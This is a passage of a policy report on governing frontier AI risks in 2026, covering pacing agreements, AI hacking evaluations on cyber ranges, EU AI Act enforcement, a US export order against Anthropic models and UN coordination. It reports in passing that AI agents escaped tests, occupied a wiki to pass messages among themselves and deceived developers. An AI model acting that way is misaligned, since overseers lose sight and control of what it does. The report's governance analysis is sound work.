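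Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar request in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need rivals or governments to take part. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days earlier.

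Those who replied to Amodei largely disagreed on who should do this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers.

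Under a pacing agreement, someone would have to define an acceptable pace, measure it in every participating company and check for cheating. The agreement would have to cover all of a developer's research computing, including models unknown to outsiders, because a limit on a single model could simply shift computing power to others. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, and the total hardly changed.

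It would also have to cover more than one country. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, this would mainly change who leads. An American company that slowed down would want proof that its Chinese competitors had done the same, and no international body has the right to collect the figures from either side.

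## Capabilities that span several sectors at once

No specialized agency has a strong claim to automated AI research, but many international bodies have a claim to some part of cyber risk, because hacking can harm every sector.

### How one skill reaches several sectors

Although their specialized equipment has little in common, hospitals, banks and power stations use the same few operating systems and web browsers, and they often rent computing from the same cloud providers. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in one of these shared products can use it in every sector until the vendor releases a fix and each customer installs it.

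The Bank for International Settlements describes banks as dependent on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and outside suppliers. Much of that software is not specific to banking. For example, about 70% of websites use the PHP programming language. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, some of which had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis.

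Shared software can disrupt several sectors even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

Breaking into a power company's office network does not automatically give an attacker control of its turbines, which often run on separate networks with specialized software. This barrier may be weakening. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on research that found AI also improving at attacks on these specialized systems.

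### What the 2026 tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

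The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network, so the institute built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over a much better protected network in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

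In these tests, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The agency still considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

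OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if it has either of two abilities:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

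Neither definition mentions a sector. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Hospitals, banks and airports all use products of this kind.

Astra still has clear limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class. Real attacks also lag behind the tests. According to Adevărul, researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 cyber extortion cases in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but none was a fully automated attack run by AI.

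OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Such limits will probably delay wider access only briefly. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027, because such models have trailed the most advanced ones by four to six months. That forecast is uncertain, since AISI cautioned earlier in the year that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

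### How five acceptable risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that five agencies, for health, aviation, finance, energy and telecommunications, each tolerate a 1% chance per year of a severe AI-related event in their own sector. A new model raises that chance from near zero to about 0.4% in each sector. Every agency finds that the model is within its limit, so none of them acts.

If each of five sectors has a 0.4% chance of a severe event in a given year, and the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. The chance of all five is 0.004⁵, or about one in a trillion. But if the events all come from a single cause that would strike the five sectors together, such as a flaw in shared software, the chance of five simultaneous crises is 0.4%.

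| Assumption | At least one severe event | All five events | Risk that each agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events are independent | 2.0% | About one in a trillion | 0.4% |
| A quarter of each sector's risk comes from a shared cause | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared cause | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The middle case is probably the most realistic, because some flaws affect everyone while others affect only one kind of equipment. All three cases produce the same number of severe events on average, one every 50 years for each of these models. They differ in whether the events arrive separately or together, and an agency cannot tell from its own sector's figure which case it is in.

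If failures in the five sectors were independent, a single authority that tolerated a 1% combined risk would reject the model. It could also give each agency a limit of 0.2%, which the model would exceed. Neither approach works as well when the failures share a cause. The combined risk is then 0.4%, which is below the authority's 1% limit, even though one failure would cause crises in all five sectors. A threshold for a cross-sector capability must therefore account for both how likely a failure is and how many sectors it would affect.

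Emergency planners may train too few specialists if they assume that crises in different sectors are independent. Suppose five sectors each have a one in 250 chance of a severe event in a given year, and a country has enough specialist teams to handle two events at a time. If the events are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about one in 1.6 million, so two teams seem more than enough. If a shared cause triggers all five events together, the chance of needing five teams is one in 250. The damage could also be more than five times that of a single crisis, because hospitals need electricity and banks need telecommunications to recover.

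Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, so its planning mainly covers the financial system.

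### Bodies with a partial claim to cyber risk

The FSB is one of several international bodies that deal with part of the problem. The table applies the five-question test to four candidates.

| Question | ITU | UN Convention against Cybercrime | UN mechanism on information security | Financial standard-setters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | In part: the security of networks | In part: crimes that people commit with computers | In part: what states do to each other's systems | In part: the stability of finance |
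| Power | Voluntary security standards | Duties on member states to punish crimes and share evidence | Recommendations that need consensus | Recommendations to national authorities |
| Access | None by right | Evidence for criminal cases, through national police and courts | None | Voluntary briefings from developers |
| Trigger | None | A crime, followed by a request from another state | None | None for a new model |
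| Reach | Wide, but states choose whether to apply the standards | Only states that ratify it | All UN members, without binding them | The FSB includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, without binding them |

The ITU's security standards group increased its projects on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. However, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards cannot determine who has to follow them, who checks compliance or what the penalties are. Governments have to decide those things.

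The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. It would help police obtain evidence from abroad after an attack. It also covers supplying hacking tools, but only tools designed or adapted primarily for crime and supplied with criminal intent, so a general-purpose AI model is unlikely to qualify. China signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

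Criminal law also applies too late for this purpose. In a paper summarized by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence or has an incident to report. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model has serious hacking ability and people could foreseeably be exposed to it.

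The UN mechanism on information security is a permanent forum that states agreed to create in 2025. It continues earlier UN talks, which produced a directory of national contacts that would be useful if an attack affected several countries. The talks also produced voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting attackers use one's territory. But these norms concern how states behave, so a company that trains a model with strong hacking skills does not breach them.

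Financial standard-setters have come closest to addressing the model itself. In August 2026 the FSB published a letter in which Bailey called on governments to support safe and responsible model release as a priority (FSB, 2026). He addressed it to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, who in most countries do not decide whether a developer may release a model. The FSB added that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In May, Bailey had asked Anthropic to brief the FSB on what Mythos was finding, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. The FSB could not compel Anthropic to give that briefing.

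### Biology and chemistry: owners for subjects but not for models

Responsibility for biological and chemical dangers is clearer than responsibility for cyber risk. The WHO deals with outbreaks, and separate treaties ban biological and chemical weapons and oblige member states to prevent people on their territory from making them. A 2004 Security Council resolution extends similar duties to all UN members.

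None of these texts expressly requires a state to test an AI model before release. A government could reasonably read its duty to prevent weapons production as including such tests, but no inspector would check whether it ran them.

Suppose a developer's tests found that the same model could help a criminal make a pathogen, a nerve agent and a computer virus. The WHO, the OPCW and the cyber bodies could each claim that one of these results fell within their mandate, but a thief who copied the model's files would obtain all three abilities. Overlapping mandates wouldn't solve this. For example, the poison ricin falls under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither gives anyone a routine right to examine a model that could explain how to make it.

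### Duplicate guidance, separate records and waiting

Finance has plenty of guidance on AI and hacking. The IMF published *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) in May and *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) in June. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) in July. British financial regulators issued a joint statement, which Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* summarizes, and the UK government has published a G7 statement on AI and cybersecurity.

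Some duplication is useful, because a bank needs advice from the authority that supervises it. However, these documents are mainly for the financial sector, so a hospital that uses the same cloud provider as a bank would have to find advice elsewhere.

Incident records tend to be divided by sector. If attackers used the same flaw against a hospital, a bank and an airport, the three victims might report to a health authority, a financial supervisor and an aviation regulator, each on its own form. Each authority would have a record of one attack, and the common cause might go unnoticed until the vendor or a security company found it. A national cybersecurity agency could connect the reports within one country, but would find this harder if the victims were in three countries. Singapore's foreign minister has proposed cross-border incident reporting as one of the first steps towards a UN convention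 on AI, according to Biometric Update.

Several bodies have also called for action that they cannot take themselves. The IMF recommends a "whole-of-nation approach" because the effects cross sectors. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) concludes that containing the systemic risk will require close international coordination. The FSB calls on governments to support safe model release, while Bailey warns that many countries have no system for managing how advanced models enter their financial sectors. These positions are sensible, but they leave each body waiting for someone else to deal with the model.

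### The case for hardening each sector

Sector bodies know their own weak points best, so arguably they should strengthen them whatever the source of the attack. An aviation regulator knows which systems an airport can safely disconnect, and a hospital knows which machines must keep running during a repair, but a general AI authority would know neither. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, hackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets in October 2026 and forced them to throw away food. Better protection for the refrigerators would have helped whether or not the hackers used AI.

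Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, largely supports this view. He says the tools and standards for protecting the UK from conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist, and that the urgency of applying them is new. His recommendations include removing unnecessary internet access, replacing old systems and practising recovery, all of which work against human attackers too. Unlike controls at the developer, hardening systems still works after people have downloaded a model that nobody can recall.

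This is the best argument for relying on existing bodies, and hardening should probably come first in any response. But a hospital cannot repair a flaw in its operating system or its cloud provider's software, so it has to wait for the vendor to fix it, along with every other customer.

Fixing software flaws quickly can also create new problems. The NCSC advises organizations to fix flaws within hours, not days, but according to Adevărul, American officials have linked rushed software updates to outages that affected Microsoft services, US air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency. Each organization may be right to update quickly, but if thousands install the same untested fix on the same day, a fault in it can disrupt all of them at once.

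Defenders would have more time to test fixes if they knew a model's abilities before its release. The developer now largely decides who gets that warning. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it gave early access to a small group that Banco de España describes as US technology, cybersecurity, financial and open-source software firms. The choice was reasonable because these firms can fix some widely used software. But no international body could require Anthropic to warn a hospital or power company in another country.

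## What national and EU regulators already cover

The European Union can demand information about a model like Mythos directly from its developer, although no international body could make Anthropic warn a foreign hospital about it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in medical devices, until December 2027 or later.

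### A mandate defined by the model

The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, but a regulator can use it before anyone has decided what the model is for.

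Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives five examples, none of which is a sector: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence (attacks on computer systems); harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights.

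A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting the duties. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), developers must always assess the first four risks on that list and look for others. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and repeat the process with stronger safeguards until it is. According to the law firm BCLP, developers send the AI Office a report on this process before selling the model.

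The code covers three of this reference's five risks by name: loss of control, large-scale persuasion, and cross-sector capabilities such as hacking. The other two, self-replication and the automation of AI research, appear in an appendix among the abilities that could lead to a systemic risk. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model can automate research, but the code doesn't specify what pace of research would be too fast.

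The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". It is still relevant to agents, which combine a model with other software, because it tells developers to take account of the software that people will foreseeably combine with the model and the computing power available when the model runs.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the code. X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

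### Reporting deadlines and two OpenAI incidents

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines. After becoming aware of an incident, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

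These categories depend on the harm done, so they can miss misbehaviour that is alarming but harmless. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. No category fits this incident well. OpenAI eventually reported it to the EU, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

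In another case, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. By then the duty to report had existed for nine months, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

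Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's main powers over general-purpose models. The Office can request documents, test models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

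By early November 2026 the office appears to have used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent one set to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so the larger batch had little to do with catastrophic risk.

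On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there were, which models caused them and which happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that her staff lacked the full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She told reporters that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office's legal right to request information is much less useful in those cases.

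The Commission therefore wants to test the most advanced models itself and is building secure environments to do so, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026) in the German trade publication etailment. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. No specialized agency has a comparable group with a legal duty to warn about models.

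Staffing is a weaker point. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, reported the addition of 38 people. A later estimate still put the total at only about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers this nowhere near enough.

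### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's similar incidents happened during tests, so the first big enforcement case may depend on whether the exemption applies.

The Commission has described its position in at least three ways:

- In September it told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run to retirement.
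- An official later said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.
- A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

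The second version is much weaker than the first. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, the Act does not require the developer to build a secure test environment beforehand, and the regulator can act only after the failure it wanted to prevent.

Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the EU AI Act does not cover the testing phase. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market. He finds no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

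The Act's text gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not accidental escapes. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble is not binding on its own. The Commission's argument is weakest for a model that the developer never meant to release, like the research model in the Hugging Face attack, and probably strongest for one that the developer also sells in Europe. Only the EU's courts can settle the matter, and they have not yet done so.

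### Voluntary federal reviews and binding state laws

The US federal government has also begun to define its role in terms of AI models, but without binding rules. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had backed away from a similar draft in May because he thought it would hinder American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

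President Trump's executive order tells federal agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that says nothing in this section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether the government might still use the review period to extract concessions from developers.

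The White House accord of 29 September covers more risks but is equally voluntary. Six companies agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes:

1. Controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and preventing models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
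3. Outside auditors who check them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord names no authority that could punish a company for ignoring it. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies have promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House says they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is also due to consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hindustan Times).

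Binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unusually, it also covers models that a company uses only internally, requiring the developer to assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send the state regular summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

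No federal law required OpenAI to disclose events like the German wiki incident. California requires disclosure of some such events, so Fortune (2026) was too broad in writing that no US legislation did. California's definition of a reportable incident would probably not have covered the wiki incident, because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

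### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This forced both models off the market ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. The department used national security export controls, which can also apply inside the country because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country.

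The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, and they stayed off worldwide for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

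Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners. The Commerce Department used them here because of concerns about the models' security capabilities, and no federal law gave it direct power to halt an unsafe release. The controls worked quickly but were poorly suited to the problem. If a model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, an American criminal is as much of a concern as a foreign one. An export order also doesn't require a developer to fix anything, and it still lets American employees use the model internally.

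The order also made foreign oversight harder. According to The New Indian Express, the EU took months to get access to Mythos for testing after the American export orders, and an EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In July, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

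The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is similarly improvising, using its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate several AI companies after the summer's breaches. That authority should let it obtain documents and testimony, which is more access than the June executive order provides. However, investigating past conduct does not determine whether the next model is safe to release.

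### China's rules for public services

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms, and can order them to suspend a service.

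These powers are stronger than any the US federal government has over persuasion, although they serve censorship as well as safety. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. China's published AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but only as non-binding guidance.

### The five questions in four jurisdictions

For national and EU rules, the answers on subject vary by risk, while those on power, access, trigger and reach vary mostly by jurisdiction. In the table, "US federal" includes voluntary arrangements, and the California column covers only the state's frontier AI law.

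| Question | EU | US federal | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: autonomous replication | Yes, as a source of systemic risk | In part: the accord covers hacking by models | In part: models that evade their developer's control | No binding rule |
| Subject: loss of control | Yes | In part: the accord | Yes | Guidance only |
| Subject: large-scale persuasion | Yes, if the manipulation is harmful | No | No | Yes, for public services |
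| Subject: AI-accelerated AI research | In part: an ability to consider | No | In part: risks from internal use | No |
| Subject: cross-sector capabilities | Yes | Yes for hacking, in part for biology and chemistry | Yes, above a high level of harm | In part: general security law |
| Power | Fines, restriction, recall | Export controls, but no power designed for unsafe models | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of services |
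| Access | Binding requests and the right to test | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The developer's own reports | Explanations and filings from providers |
| Trigger | Training threshold, market launch, serious incident | None that binds | Critical incident, regular summaries | Launch of a public service |
| Reach | Any company that sells in the EU | Most leading Western developers | Several of the same developers | Services to the public in China |

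The EU covers these capabilities best, and much better than any of the international bodies examined earlier. The main uncertainty is how its rules apply to internal models. California has the clearest rule on internal models but the weakest access, because it has to rely on what the developer writes.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would address internal use most directly. They are outsiders who work at the developer for long periods and can see models, logs and experiments before any release. Anthropic has committed to accepting them.

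An evaluator already there in June could have asked why OpenAI's hacking test continued after the first alert. METR's six-day visit came only after the attack. Continuous access would also help with AI-accelerated AI research, where a warning is more likely to come from a trend than from a single event.

The value of such access depends on whom the evaluators report to. The inspectors stationed at US nuclear power plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, while the auditors under the White House accord report to a committee of the company's own board. A developer can also withdraw access from evaluators it has invited when their findings become inconvenient. A law could prevent this by giving evaluators a right to enter and a duty to inform the regulator. The EU has part of such a law, since Virkkunen describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation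 under the AI Act, but an outside test of a finished model shows much less than a permanent presence during research.

### Would rules in the host states be enough?

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. One argument is that if those two governments had good rules, the rest of the world would not need an international body.

The June order is strong evidence for this. A single letter from one department removed two of the world's most advanced models from every country within a day, which no UN agency could have done. Host states have authority over the company's offices, employees and, often, servers. They can act against a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, whereas a foreign regulator mostly depends on the company wanting access to its market. If the EU recalled a model, the developer could keep running it in California, and an escaped agent could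 still attack a server in Germany.

But the host states would first have to adopt such rules. The American federal government prefers voluntary commitments, and internal models are largely unregulated under Chinese law. Each government also has a reason to wait for the other, since slowing its own developers may help its rival's. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has promised to coordinate regulation with the other.

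A host state also acts mainly for its own citizens. In June, the United States used its strongest power to deny foreigners access, which hindered an allied regulator. Even good domestic rules might leave out people abroad. California's law would not have shortened Australia's 84-day wait to learn of the Medicare incident, because it requires reports to California, not to foreign victims. The EU's rules have a similar limit. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had happened in Europe, as its mandate requires, and an incident in Australia falls outside that mandate.

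States are worst off when they have neither a major developer nor a regulator able to examine one. Kenya could ban a model, but a developer would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market, so threatening a ban would not get Kenyan officials access to its test results. Kenya could benefit indirectly if a developer made its model safer for everyone to satisfy EU regulators. But safety reports to the AI Office are confidential, and Kenya would have no right to see one even if it described a danger to Kenyan hospitals.

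A host state has less control over a model once people can download it. The June order worked because Anthropic itself could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government can punish a company that publishes a model's weights, but it cannot retrieve the downloaded copies.

Rules in two or three host states could therefore supply most of the power and access that international bodies lack, especially for internal models kept on the developer's own servers. To be sufficient for other countries, the rules would also have to require host states to share warnings with them. No American, Chinese or EU rule described here gives outside governments a right to that information.

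## What coordination among existing bodies can and cannot do

In coordination, each body keeps its own mandate but exchanges information with the others, divides up work with them or acts at the same time as they do. The quickest way to get warnings to countries that have no right to receive them is for the bodies holding the warnings to agree to share them, which doesn't require a treaty.

Coordination cannot create a power that none of the participants has, such as a right to enter an AI developer's laboratory.

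### What participants can lend each other

Bodies that coordinate cannot always combine their existing powers. UNESCO's purposes include science and the IAEA has inspectors, but the IAEA's members gave it those inspectors for nuclear activities, so it can't send them into a data centre to inspect AI research on UNESCO's behalf. Confidentiality rules can also stop a body from sharing information, such as the safety reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office.

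Of the five questions in the test, coordination helps most with the trigger, because participants can agree that whoever learns of a certain kind of event must tell the others within a fixed time. It helps somewhat with access, since a body can receive records that another participant holds, but not records that only the developer has. It can extend reach, but only as far as the participants' territories, if each applies the same standard at home. It does not change subject or power, though a good division of labour can stop two bodies from each assuming the other is handling a problem.

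Coordination suits some risks much better than others. When one software flaw affects several sectors, the authorities in those sectors gain a lot by comparing their records. But the developer holds nearly all the evidence about AI-accelerated AI research, so the authorities would have little to compare.

### The UN's working group, scientific panel and dialogue

The UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO, wrote the 2024 white paper. Its members are staff of UN organizations, and it reports to a committee of the Chief Executives Board. They compare plans, write joint guidance and try to avoid duplicating each other's projects. The heads of the organizations can adopt the group's proposals for their own staff, but the group cannot require anything of a government or a developer. It could still help with little effort, for example by getting the WHO, ICAO and the ITU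 to record AI incidents in the same way.

The General Assembly approved the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the members serve for three years. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

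The Panel has much less power than that objection suggests. Its yearly report has to be relevant to policy but cannot prescribe it, and the Panel has no right to see developers' logs.

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion. A yearly meeting can build support for common rules, but it is too infrequent to provide timely warning of an emergency. If an AI agent escaped the week after the Geneva meeting, delegates would not meet again for about ten months.

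### The Second Committee's vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Seventy-nine countries voted for it and 57 against. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian reports give 42. The higher figure seems more likely because it brings the total to 183 countries, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a vote on trade, so it may have confused the two counts.

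The draft has 13 paragraphs and excludes military uses of AI. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) adds that it seeks wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolizing the technology. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, India and China were among those in favour, 72news.ru reports. The full General Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

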